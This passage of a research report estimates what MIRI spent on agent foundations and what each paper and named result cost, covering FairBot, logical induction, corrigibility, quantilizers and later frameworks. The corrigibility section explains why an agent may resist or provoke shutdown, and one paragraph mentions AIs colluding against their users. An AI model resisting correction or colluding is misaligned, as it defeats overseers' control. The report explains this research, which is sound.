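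The low estimate is meant to cover only the direct cost of published theory. Through 2016, it is the middle figure minus a quarter for overhead, since management and fundraising made up 23% of MIRI's expenses in 2024. From 2017 on, it is half the middle figure, to exclude both overhead and unpublished theory. Half is a guess, and the cut should be larger if most of the theory in those years was private. For 2020, the low estimate is $0.96 million, slightly more than the pay of five researchers at $178,000 each.

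The high estimate counts everything MIRI spent through 2022. One argument for this is that Soares called the new research "quite contiguous with our Agent-Foundations-style research" and said it attacked the same sort of problem from new angles. On that view, MIRI ran a single program that changed its methods in 2017. After 2022, the estimate counts only the research program and its share of overhead, which is 65% of expenses at the 2024 ratio ($3.25 million ÷ $5.01 million), and for 2024 it counts half of that amount. It is best read as an upper limit because it includes the machine learning agenda, MIRI's outreach before 2023 and some governance research.

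The middle estimate seems the most reasonable of the three for agent foundations itself. MIRI treated the software work as a separate program with different staff requirements, and distinguished it from agent foundations when describing its priorities. The high estimate is suited to assessing what donors got for funding MIRI's technical research as a whole, which would also require counting whatever the machine learning and software programs produced.

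Most of the uncertainty comes from the years after 2018, because MIRI was much larger by then. It spent $32.8 million from 2019 through 2023, so raising the agent foundations share in those years by ten percentage points adds $3.3 million to the total, as much as MIRI spent on everything from 2013 through 2015. The middle estimate assumes a share of 25% for those years, and a share of 50% would raise it from $16.5 million to $24.7 million. Even with the 25% share, about 70% of the middle estimate comes from 2017 or later, when agent foundations was no longer MIRI's main focus and much of its research was private.

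## What papers, posts and named results did the money produce?

MIRI published about 56 papers and reports on agent foundations from 2013 to 2021, only two of them in journals. By the end of 2016, it had released 44 of the 56 and spent about a tenth of the $50.1 million it would spend through 2024. About ten of the ideas in this work have names that other researchers use. Some are theorems, others are definitions, and one is mainly a set of unsolved problems.

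### Counting the papers

The count starts from MIRI's publications list, which had 118 articles and five books on July 12, 2026. Of the articles, 31 are from before 2013, 80 are from 2013 to 2021, and seven are from 2024 and 2025. The list has nothing from 2022 or 2023. The seven most recent articles deal with AI policy, AI testing and computing power.

The table below counts each of the 80 entries once, under the year MIRI gives it. "Agent foundations" here means work on idealized reasoning, decision-making, self-reference, corrigibility and inferring preferences. It excludes forecasting, history, AI strategy, general introductions and the machine learning agenda. The columns to the right of "Agent foundations" sort those entries by the most formal kind of publication MIRI names, so a preprint with an abridged version in conference proceedings counts as a conference paper.

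| Year | All entries | Agent foundations | Journal | Conference | Workshop | Book chapter | Preprint | Reports, drafts and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 22 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| 2014 | 17 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 2015 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2016 | 12 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 2017 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2018 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
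| 2019 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2020–2021 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 80 | 56 | 2 | 11 | 5 | 2 | 12 | 24 |

The 24 entries excluded from the count include a history of the Asilomar conference and a paper on selecting embryos for intelligence. Some of the included entries are debatable. A stricter count might drop an annotated bibliography, an introduction to a theorem in logic, and four papers on subjects such as inferring the preferences of irrational people, which would leave 50.

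Nearly half of the 56 are technical reports, working papers, drafts or short notes that MIRI issued itself. The two journal articles came out in 2019 and 2020, years after MIRI first posted them, and a third paper is listed as forthcoming. Counting only journal and conference papers gives a total of 13.

MIRI also lists multiple versions of a paper inconsistently. The work on "reflective oracles" has one entry, although it came out as a technical report, a preprint and an abridged conference paper. Logical induction has three entries, and the main result on cooperation between programs has two. MIRI's *New Paper* (2014) described one of those two as "essentially a shortened version" of the other. Merging the duplicates would reduce the count from 56 to 53.

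MIRI's list leaves out posts on online forums, where much of the later theory first appeared. At least four major forum sequences belong to this period. "Embedded Agency" (2018), "Cartesian Frames" (2020) and "Finite Factored Sets" (2021) also became papers on the list, but "Infra-Bayesianism" (2020) did not, so a count based on the list omits it. Adding the sequences raises the total by four, or by one if each is merged with its paper.

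### Programs that cooperate by proof

The earliest named result concerns a prisoner's dilemma in which each player is a computer program that can read the other's source code before choosing. In the 1980s, R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot. No opponent can exploit it by defecting while it cooperates. But two CliqueBots will defect against each other if their code differs at all, even if it does the same thing.

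Barasz and colleagues wanted programs that could recognize a cooperative opponent by its behavior. Their FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. FairBot can't be exploited as long as the axioms do not prove anything false.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is less obvious because each is looking for a proof about the other, and both could fail to find one and defect. According to the theorem, any formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P.

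Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does, and write □A for "A is provable". The argument then has three steps:

1. From the two programs' code, □A → B and □B → A.
2. A proof of "A and B" would yield a proof of A and a proof of B, so □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable.

Both programs find the proof and cooperate. The argument depends on what the programs do, so it still works if they are written in different programming languages.

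FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though it could do better by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against the program that always cooperates. They did not find a best program of this kind, and they describe several obstacles to even defining one.

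These programs may search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches and used it to show that two FairBots with large enough limits still cooperate. Critch posted the paper in 2016, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it in 2019.

Other researchers have continued this line of work. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) examines how FairBot fares against programs that achieve cooperation in other ways. One such program runs its opponent's code and copies the resulting action, but sometimes acts without running the code so that two such programs don't simulate each other forever. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI safety* that supporters of this method consider it more robust than FairBot's proof-based method.

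The mathematician Levine uses FairBot as the opening example in an invitation to other mathematicians to work on AI safety. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have formalized this kind of proof-based game theory in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with software that writes the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs. How long two actual programs need to search remains an open problem. Levine also warns that the result could be dangerous, because AI systems that can read each other's code might collude against the people they work for.

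The author list alone doesn't show who deserves credit for FairBot. Barasz and colleagues attribute the proof that two FairBots cooperate to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev, who is not one of the paper's six authors. LaVictoire writes in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner’s Dilemma* that the project grew out of ideas about decision theory on the forum LessWrong. The project took shape at a MIRI workshop in April 2013, along with two others. MIRI's accounts include the cost of the workshop, but not the time people spent on the earlier forum discussions.

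### Logical induction

Logical induction is MIRI's answer to the problem about the digits of π. The full paper came out in September 2016. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) is a shorter version by the same five authors that appeared at a conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge. It omits the proofs, which are in the full paper's long appendices.

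The definition describes a market that runs for endless days. Each day, the reasoner gives every statement a price between 0 and 1, which is its probability. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of statements it has proved. A trader is a rule that determines which shares to buy and sell from each day's prices. Each share pays $1 if its statement is true.

On any given day, many statements are still undecided, so a trader's holdings do not have a single definite value. The holdings are therefore valued under every assignment of "true" and "false" that is consistent with what the theorem prover has established so far. A trader exploits the market if, over time, these possible values have a lower limit but no upper limit. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits its prices. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out its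 trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

One consequence is that the price of every statement eventually settles down. Suppose that the price of some statement kept moving back and forth forever, falling below 40 cents and then rising above 60 cents. A trader could buy one share each time the price fell below 40 cents and sell it each time the price rose above 60 cents. After k rounds, its profit would be at least

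k × ($0.60 − $0.40) = $0.20k.

It would never hold more than one share, so it could never be more than 40 cents behind, while its profit would have no upper limit. The definition rules this out. The price must therefore stop swinging between 40 and 60 cents, and the same argument works for any other pair of prices. This is only a sketch of the proof, and Garrabrant and colleagues say it leaves out a number of crucial details.

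Similar arguments produce the other properties. If two statements contradict each other but their long-run prices add up to more than $1, a trader can sell both and keep the difference. The long-run prices therefore obey the ordinary laws of probability. They also stay strictly between 0 and 1 for any statement that the theorem prover can neither prove nor disprove, which matters because standard probability theory gives no way to revise a belief held with complete certainty.

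The conference paper lists twelve properties that philosophers and mathematicians have wanted from this kind of reasoning, some of them proposed decades earlier. Garrabrant and colleagues built only two of them into the design of logical inductors: a computer can calculate the probabilities, and efficient traders cannot exploit them. The other ten follow from these two and include being well calibrated, so that about 70% of the statements given a probability of 70% are true, and expecting one's future beliefs to be more accurate than one's present ones.

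The main theorem is that an algorithm can satisfy this definition. A computer can list all the efficient traders, limit how much each can lose, and combine them into one large trader, giving less weight to those further down the list. Each day, the algorithm looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist because the definition requires traders to respond smoothly to price changes. If the combined trader would buy a share at 50 cents and sell it at 51, then at some price in between it does neither. Because the combined trader's profits and its members' losses are both limited, no member can make unlimited profits.

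The algorithm is far too slow to use. Garrabrant and colleagues add that it does not decide what is worth thinking about, and that its good properties hold only in the long run, with poor guarantees about how long that is. A logical inductor could therefore assign absurd probabilities to the answers to a question when someone needs to know the right one. MIRI's money produced a definition and a proof that an algorithm satisfies it.

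Levine suggests using logical inductors in programs that meet unfamiliar opponents. FairBot only checks whether it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, but a program may need to estimate how likely cooperation is before any proof is available. A logical inductor can supply that probability and revise it as more proofs come in.

*Logical Induction* traces the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950 and acknowledges earlier work that treated probabilities as market prices. A commenter on LessWrong did not dispute that the theorem was new, but argued that the paper should also have mentioned "defensive forecasting", an earlier method of making predictions that a betting opponent cannot profit from.

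The different versions also complicate any citation count. The computer science bibliography dblp has two entries for *Logical Induction* in 2016 because the authors posted it in two preprint archives, and the conference paper is a separate item. Whether a citation index merges these records could change the total considerably.

### Corrigibility and quantilizers

An AI system is corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or turn it off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, presented the idea at a workshop of the AAAI, a major AI conference. They argued that most goals give an agent a reason to resist correction, because it can usually achieve more of its goal if it keeps running. They then studied the shutdown problem as a small model of the larger difficulty. A solution would have to meet five conditions:

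- The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent the pressing.
- It has no incentive to cause the pressing.
- Any new agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

An obvious approach is to give the agent its normal goal while the button is unpressed and a reward for shutting down once someone presses it, but the size of the reward is hard to choose. Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 10 points and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. The agent can give up one point to lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. Its expected scores are as follows.

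| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make pressing less likely | Make pressing more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

With no reward, the agent uses resources to keep people from pressing the button. With a reward of 20, it uses resources to get them to press it, and Soares and colleagues warn that an agent might do this by behaving harmfully on purpose. It does neither when the reward equals the value of its normal work. But an agent that is indifferent to the button has no reason to keep it working or to build one into its successors. Soares and colleagues knew of no solution that met all five conditions.

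In 2019 another researcher described an agent design and proved that it met the five conditions, plus a sixth, under stated assumptions that included a non-hostile environment. Yudkowsky had not read the paper but doubted that it achieved what its abstract claimed. Another critic asked how an agent that receives only a signal from the button could tell whether a person had pressed it or a rock had fallen on it. The researcher replied that the proof concerned a precisely defined property, and that nobody could guarantee perfect safety in every possible world. A 2026 AAAI workshop paper restated the five conditions as its definition of corrigibility.

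The word "corrigibility" has spread more widely than the 2015 paper's theorems. By late 2019 the new proof's author had found that people in AI safety used the word to mean many different things, and later tried to avoid it in technical papers. Someone who uses the word may have taken only the name from the 2015 paper, so counting mentions would overstate how much researchers have built on its theorems.

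Yudkowsky remembered coining the word "corrigibility" until a reader found a Facebook comment from May 2014 in which Robert Miles had suggested it. Yudkowsky then agreed that Miles had invented the word, and noted that inventing a name is different from inventing the concept. "Corrigibility", the paper, had four authors, three of whom worked at MIRI. The fourth, Stuart Armstrong, worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and came up with the technique of making an agent indifferent to its shutdown button. Fractional credit, which divides a paper equally among the organizations associated with it, would give MIRI half of the paper.

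Jessica Taylor introduced quantilizers at an AAAI workshop in 2016 to address the risk that an agent searching for the very best way to reach a badly specified goal may find a disastrous one. A quantilizer starts with a range of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by how well they achieve the goal, and picks at random from the top few percent. If it picks from the top 1%, each action is at most 100 times as likely as it was in the original range, so the expected harm is at most 100 times that of the ordinary behavior. This guarantee is useful only if the ordinary behavior is very safe. Picking from a larger share of the actions strengthens the guarantee but usually worsens performance.

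### Agents that reason about other agents

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano used reflective oracles to avoid a paradox that easily arises when two players try to predict each other. Suppose a program asks a perfect predictor whether the program is more likely to output 1 than 0, then does the opposite. Neither "yes" nor "no" can be right. A reflective oracle is an idealized predictor that may answer at random, but only when the probability in question is exactly at the threshold, which is 50% in this example. If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the random answer is allowed. The three showed that a single oracle can do this for all programs of this kind at once, including programs that consult it about one another. An abridged version of their paper appeared at a conference on logic and rationality that year.

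In 2016 Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein applied reflective oracles to the grain of truth problem, an older question in game theory. Players who learn about one another by Bayesian reasoning can go badly wrong if they give zero probability to what the others are doing. A player who tries to avoid this by considering every strategy that opponents might use often ends up with a strategy too complicated to be on the list, and an opponent who reasons the same way has the same problem. Leike and colleagues constructed a set of strategies large enough to include the best responses of players who consider the whole set. They presented the work at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Reflective oracles are not computable, so the solution, like logical induction, is theoretical.

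Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in a 2017 preprint, is MIRI's main proposal for how an agent should choose when others can predict it. An agent following the theory asks which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, given that the same procedure may be running elsewhere, for example in a copy of the agent or in the mind of someone predicting it. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it cooperates, because the copy's choice is the output of the same procedure.

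Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein made the case for functional decision theory to philosophers in "Cheating Death in Damascus", which appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2020. The title refers to a story in which Death tells a man in Damascus that they will meet the next day. The man can stay or pay to travel to Aleppo, but Death has already predicted which he will choose and will be waiting there. If the man follows causal decision theory, he cannot settle on a choice, because deciding on either city gives him a reason to prefer the other. If he follows functional decision theory, he sees that Death's prediction will match his decision, so he stays and saves the cost of the trip.

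Work on this theory also began earlier than its date suggests. MIRI's list includes Yudkowsky's "Timeless Decision Theory" from 2010, and Wei Dai, who did not work for MIRI, had proposed the closely related "updateless decision theory" on LessWrong in 2009. Spending since 2013 therefore paid for a clearer statement and defense of the idea, but some of the original thinking came earlier or cost MIRI nothing.

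### Embedded agency and the later frameworks

"Embedded Agency", by Demski and Garrabrant, surveys unsolved problems and proves no central theorem. According to MIRI's *Revisions*, the paper grew out of a series of slides and blog posts from 2018. MIRI posted it in February 2019 and revised it twice in 2020, so the same work exists as a forum sequence and three versions of a preprint. Demski and Garrabrant start from the observation that standard theories treat an agent like someone playing a video game, who is outside the game and affects it only through the controls. A real agent is made of the same material as its surroundings, is smaller than the world it must understand, and may change itself. They group the resulting problems under four headings: making decisions, modeling a world that contains the agent, building trustworthy successors, and keeping the agent's own parts from working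 against it.

Garrabrant's next two frameworks are attempts at the mathematics that such agents need. A Cartesian frame is a table with a row for each thing the agent might do, a column for each thing its environment might do, and the resulting state of the world in each cell. If the rows are "take an umbrella" and "leave it" and the columns are "rain" and "sun", the agent can ensure that it has an umbrella, since it has one in every cell of the first row, but it can't ensure that the weather is dry. The same world can be divided into rows and columns in many ways, so researchers can use the framework to compare different boundaries between the agent and its environment. Garrabrant published a sequence of posts on Cartesian frames in 2020 and a paper, with Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild, in 2021.

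Finite factored sets, which Garrabrant presented in 2021, are a way of working out which events come before others. Two coin tosses have four possible outcomes, and specifying the result of each coin picks out exactly one of them, so the two coins are "factors" of the set of outcomes. The history of a variable is the smallest group of factors that determines its value. The first coin's history is just that coin, while the history of whether the coins match includes both. One variable comes before another if its history is contained in the other's, so the first coin comes before the variable for whether they match. Garrabrant proved a theorem linking these histories to statistical independence, which makes it possible to infer facts about time order from data. The usual method uses Judea Pearl's causal diagrams, which start from a fixed list of variables. Garrabrant's method also considers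 variables that can be defined from those on the list.

Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is for agents that cannot describe the whole world in detail. For example, an agent might know that every second digit in a sequence is 0 but have no idea what determines the rest. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis must still assign probabilities to the other digits, and those probabilities may be badly wrong. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can instead be the set of all probability distributions in which every second digit is 0. The agent then chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result across the set. Kosoy and Appel also worked out how such an agent should update its beliefs without regretting its earlier plans. Statisticians and economists had used sets of probabilities before, so the new part is mainly the theory of learning and updating built on them.

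### Papers with a doubtful claim to a place

"Risks from Learned Optimization" is the hardest paper to classify, because it grew out of the concerns under the last heading of "Embedded Agency", about an agent's parts working against it, but its subject is machine learning. Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik, Joar Skalse and Garrabrant posted it in June 2019. They asked what happens if training produces a system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and that goal differs from the one it was trained on.

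The paper's authors came from several organizations, so MIRI's share depends on how credit is divided. The table leaves the paper out of agent foundations, and including it would raise the total only from 56 to 57. The paper matters more to a list of named results, because "inner alignment", its term for getting a trained system to pursue the intended goal, is among the best-known terms in AI safety. If the paper is included, MIRI's most influential work of 2019 is arguably a contribution to the study of machine learning.

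"Safely Interruptible Agents", a 2016 conference paper by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong, is about how to stop a learning system without teaching it to avoid being stopped. That clearly falls within corrigibility, so the table counts it. But Orseau worked at Google DeepMind and Armstrong at Oxford, so it is doubtful how much of the paper MIRI's money produced. It is also hard to tell from the byline how much MIRI paid for some of Kosoy's work, because Kosoy was for a time an outside research associate of MIRI.

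## What does a paper or a named result cost, and how much does the counting matter?

On the middle spending estimate, MIRI spent about $290,000 on agent foundations for each paper it listed and about $1.65 million for each named result. Other defensible ways of counting give from about $0.7 million to $6 million per named result. The figure depends most on whether MIRI's software research is counted as agent foundations spending and on which years are included.

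### The basic ratios

The ten named results counted here are robust cooperation (FairBot and its relatives), corrigibility, reflective oracles, logical induction, quantilizers, functional decision theory, embedded agency, Cartesian frames, infra-Bayesianism and finite factored sets. The first six date from 2013 to 2017 and the other four from 2018 to 2021.

Counting researcher-years takes more guesswork. MIRI's review of 2015 named four researchers hired between March and December, which works out to about four researcher-years for the whole team. In 2016 MIRI had six research fellows, joined by an assistant in September, or about 6.3 researcher-years. Multiplying such figures by the agent foundations shares in the middle spending estimate gives about 48 researcher-years of agent foundations work from 2013 to 2024. This total assumes two researchers a year in 2013 and 2014 and five a year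 after 2020, because there is little evidence for those years.

All amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Spending estimate | Total | Per journal or conference paper | Per paper of any kind | Per named result | Per researcher-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 2013–2024 | 9.4 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Middle, 2013–2024 | 16.5 | 1.27 | 0.29 | 1.65 | 0.34 |
| High, 2013–2024 | 43.3 | 3.33 | 0.77 | 4.33 | – |
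| Middle, 2013–2017 only | 5.8 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| Middle, 2018–2024 only | 10.7 | 10.7 | 1.79 | 2.68 | 0.35 |

The high estimate has no figure per researcher-year because it also paid for people working on other projects.

A researcher-year cost about the same through 2017 as it did afterward, but a paper cost about 15 times as much in the later period because each researcher produced fewer of them. MIRI listed 50 agent foundations papers for about 18 researcher-years through 2017, or nearly three per researcher-year. It listed six for the next 31 or so researcher-years.

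Nondisclosure and the move to online forums explain some of this drop, but MIRI had also decided to write fewer papers. According to MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017), Soares considered the time spent drafting write-ups one of its main errors of 2016, and it planned to spend less in 2017. If that freed researchers to find more results, the cost per paper would rise even as the research improved.

The smallest team produced the cheapest papers. In July 2015, Soares told donors that three researchers had recently published five conference papers in a year, had two more accepted, and had written about ten technical reports. Half of MIRI's 2014 spending plus half of its 2015 spending is $1.3 million, or about $76,000 for each of the 17 papers and reports.

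### Two ways to price a named result

Suppose someone charges all of MIRI's expenses to its named results. For 2013 to 2017, this gives

$7.2 million ÷ 6 = $1.2 million each.

Extending the period to 2022 brings in the other four results, and the average triples:

$36.8 million ÷ 10 = $3.7 million each.

The four later results would then have cost $7.4 million each ($29.6 million ÷ 4), six times as much as the earlier ones. But most of that $29.6 million went to work other than agent foundations. Under the middle estimate of MIRI's agent foundations spending, including the later results raises the average cost per result only from $0.96 million to $1.35 million. The later results then cost about $1.9 million each, still twice as much as the earlier ones, but much of the apparent drop in productivity comes from counting spending on the software project as spending on theory.

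The cost per result also depends on who picks the results. When Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's work in 2016, it looked at five papers or results from 2015 and 2016 that MIRI considered among its best. Dividing the $3.1 million attributed to those two years by five gives about $610,000 per result. Only three of the ten named results date from those years (reflective oracles, logical induction and quantilizers), so the same spending comes to about $1 million each.

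### What did logical induction cost?

MIRI spent $3.4 million in total in 2015 and 2016, when it paid for most of the work on logical induction, so the work in those years cost at most that much. It almost certainly cost much less, because MIRI was also running workshops, starting a machine learning agenda and writing about 20 other papers on agent foundations.

Staff time gives a better estimate. Scott Garrabrant started working on the problem in 2013, before he had any contact with MIRI, and became a MIRI contractor in the spring of 2015. By late that year, MIRI had one algorithm whose probabilities respected logical relationships between statements and another that learned statistical patterns, such as how often a digit occurs, but the two methods seemed incompatible. In February 2016, Garrabrant realized that both goals were special cases of making a market that no gambler could beat,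 and he and Jessica Taylor worked out the core of the proof the same day. The team then spent about six months making the theory cleaner and posted the paper on September 12.

Assume that Garrabrant worked on this full time for a year and a half, and that each of the four co-authors gave it half their time for the last seven months:

1.5 + (4 × ½ × 7/12) ≈ 2.7 researcher-years.

In 2016, MIRI's whole budget came to about $280,000 per researcher ($1.76 million ÷ 6.3), so the cost was

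2.7 × $280,000 ≈ $750,000.

If the co-authors had worked on nothing else for those seven months, the total would be about $1.1 million. Garrabrant's time alone comes to $420,000. The estimate leaves out unpaid work before 2015 and the cost of finding Garrabrant, whom MIRI hired after a series of workshops and a summer program that it paid for. It also includes work that led to separate papers on the two earlier algorithms, so adding those months to the cost of those papers would count them twice.

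Even if the $750,000 figure is right, a donor could not expect to get another result like this one for that amount. MIRI paid several people to work on several problems without knowing which would yield something important. Some projects made little progress, and a donor who wanted the successful one had to fund the others too.

### Changing one choice at a time

The table below starts from $1.65 million per named result, the middle estimate for 2013 to 2024, and changes one choice in each row. Totals are in millions of dollars.

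| Change | Calculation | Cost per result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge agent foundations with the high estimate | 43.3 ÷ 10 | $4.33M | +163% |
| Count only seven results | 16.5 ÷ 7 | $2.36M | +43% |
| Give half credit for four shared results | 16.5 ÷ 8 | $2.06M | +25% |
| Convert to 2024 prices | 19.8 ÷ 10 | $1.98M | +20% |
| Start in 2010 | 19.4 ÷ 11 | $1.76M | +7% |
| Add "inner alignment" | 16.5 ÷ 11 | $1.50M | −9% |
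| Leave out unpublished theory | 12.6 ÷ 10 | $1.26M | −24% |
| Leave out overhead | 12.4 ÷ 10 | $1.24M | −25% |
| Leave out spending in 2022–2024 | 12.1 ÷ 10 | $1.21M | −26% |
| End in 2017 | 5.8 ÷ 6 | $0.96M | −42% |

Starting the count earlier, in 2010, makes little difference because MIRI was small then and because Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory is added as an eleventh result. The end year matters much more because MIRI spent most of its money after it had published most of its papers.

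**Unpublished work.** The high estimate changes the answer more than anything else in the table, because it adds the cost of the software research but no results. Leaving out unpublished theory has a smaller effect. That row assumes a third of the theory since 2017 stayed private, as the low spending estimate implies.

The list of seven results leaves out embedded agency because it is mainly a set of open problems, functional decision theory because it restates earlier ideas, and corrigibility because the paper of that name did not solve the problem it posed. Someone who thinks a well-posed problem is worth as much as a theorem would include at least two of these three.

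The overhead row excludes overhead, which is a quarter of the spending. Research funders also have to decide whether to count it. According to *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return*, each dollar of direct research costs at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) corresponds to about $1.50 once overhead is included, so leaving overhead out would make a paper look a third cheaper. The article favors total costs for judging what taxpayers get, because overhead supports the research too. The same argument applies to MIRI's donors.

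**Shared authorship.** Robust cooperation, corrigibility, reflective oracles and infra-Bayesianism all had contributors based outside MIRI, so that row gives MIRI half the credit for each. Sharing matters more for the journal and conference papers. At least seven of the 13 have an author from elsewhere, and halving MIRI's credit for those seven raises the cost per paper from $1.27 million to $1.74 million. The problem is smaller in university chemistry. Rosenbloom, Ginther and colleagues (*The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity*, 2015) gave every university full credit for a joint paper, and found that such papers were 13% of the total in 1990 and 22% in 2009.

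US consumer prices rose about 35% from 2013 to 2024. Converting to 2024 dollars raises the earlier spending by 31% and the later spending by 14%, which slightly narrows the gap between the two periods.

Matching a year's spending to the same year's papers can be badly wrong because papers can come out well after the research is done. In its review of 2015, MIRI listed nine papers on its agenda that had come out that year, but only two reported research done in 2015. Another eight papers based on that year's research had yet to appear in final form. If all results took a year to come out, the spending from 2013 to 2017 would have paid for the 41 papers listed under 2014 to 2018, at about $140,000 each instead of $115,000.

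Journals can take longer. If the two delayed journal articles, and a 2018 conference paper that MIRI lists under 2017, are counted in the years they were actually published, the cost per journal or conference paper in the later period falls from $10.7 million to $2.7 million. The row that leaves out 2022 to 2024 allows for more delay, on the assumption that the work of those years has yet to produce its results.

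**Forum posts.** Adding posts does not change the number of named results, but it transforms the cost per item. MIRI's researchers and collaborators wrote 139 posts in 2015 on a forum that MIRI had launched for this research. Counting only the 11 papers listed for that year gives a cost of $150,000 each. Counting the posts as well gives

$1.65 million ÷ (11 + 139) = $11,000 each.

In 2018, the cost was about $610,000 for each of two papers, or about $38,000 per item if we also count the roughly 30 posts and other write-ups mentioned in MIRI's review of that year. Researchers had moved much of their published work to forums by then, so counting only papers understates 2018's output more than 2015's. The figures that include posts are not strictly comparable between the two years, because the 2018 review picked out notable items and the 2015 total covers every top-level post. Many posts were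 early versions of papers, so counting both includes some work twice.

Combining the choices produces much wider differences. The cost per named result is $0.68 million using the low spending estimate for 2013 to 2017, and $6.2 million using the high estimate for 2013 to 2024 and the list of seven. The same low estimate gives about $80,000 per paper of any kind, while the high estimate gives $3.3 million per journal or conference paper, roughly 40 times as much.

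### When one result carries most of the value

Research papers differ too much for an average to be informative. Bornmann and Leydesdorff (2016), in *Skewness of citation impact data and covariates of citation distributions*, examined almost three million articles published in 1990, 2000 and 2010. The most-cited 10% of articles from 2010 received nearly half of all citations, and 68.5% in the humanities. Among articles from 1990, the less-cited half received under 10% of citations.

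If agent foundations follows the same pattern, about six of its 56 papers account for half its influence. The average cost of $290,000 per paper would then be misleading, because those six were a bargain at that price while many of the others had little effect. Bornmann and Leydesdorff also note that many studies question whether citations measure quality, so the papers' value could be more or less concentrated than their citations.

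MIRI called logical induction "possibly our most significant technical result to date". The result also solved several outstanding problems it was not meant to address, concerning how an agent can trust a smarter successor. MIRI had given that question low priority in 2016 and expected only limited progress, but it rated the year's progress there "modest-to-strong".

If logical induction is worth as much as the other nine named results combined, MIRI would have produced half as much value without it. By the staff-time estimate, MIRI would have saved only about 5% of the $16.5 million. Going from ten results to nine would by itself raise the average cost per result by only 11%, so the average would change little despite the loss of half the value.

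This also makes short periods unreliable. An evaluator who stopped counting in August 2016 would have included nearly all the money that paid for logical induction but missed the result by a month. MIRI (2019) told donors that years can pass between sizeable results in this kind of research. If that is true, as it may well be, a few years without one are only weak evidence of failure, and a single success does little to show that another will follow.

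Spending more on a researcher does not reliably produce exceptional papers either. According to *Big Science vs. Little Science*, the best article by a researcher with twice the average funding should attract 58% more citations than the best article by one typical colleague. But it received 14% fewer, on average, than the best article from a random pair of researchers with half as much money each. Two small grants also yielded 20% more high-impact articles than one twice the size. If theoretical AI safety works the same way, spreading money across more researchers would improve the chance of a major result, though such a small field may not have many more qualified people to fund.

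### What the next dollar buys

A donor deciding whether to give needs the marginal cost, which is the cost of the additional output the donation makes possible. This can differ greatly from the average. Rosenbloom and colleagues studied chemistry at 147 American universities and found that the average cost per paper fell from about $80,000 in 1990 to about $40,000 in the early 2000s. They also found that an extra $1 million in funding for a university led to six or seven more papers the following year, or about $150,000 each. One likely reason for the gap is that universities pay most faculty salaries themselves, so chemists would publish some papers even without the research money.

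Estimates for other fields vary widely. Rosenbloom and colleagues cite a study of American universities across all disciplines in which another $1 million of federal money produced about ten papers. They also cite a study of energy technologies in which $1 million of government funding produced only one or two, sometimes after a delay of up to ten years. Among NIH applicants, winning a grant led to about one additional publication over five years. That figure is probably too low, because some unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere.

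Extra papers are not necessarily important. *Political Hegemony, Imitation Isomorphism, and Project Familiarity* (2024) used data on 9,501 grants to American social scientists and found that funding increased their output and overall impact, but did not significantly increase their papers in the most-cited journals. Funding mostly raised the low end, by leading them to send less work to low-prestige journals. In *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026), American grants for education research were associated with more publications but fewer citations per publication, although the evidence for fewer citations was weaker in one of the four funding divisions. If most of the value of agent foundations lies in a few results, this pattern matters more to a donor than the average cost of a paper.

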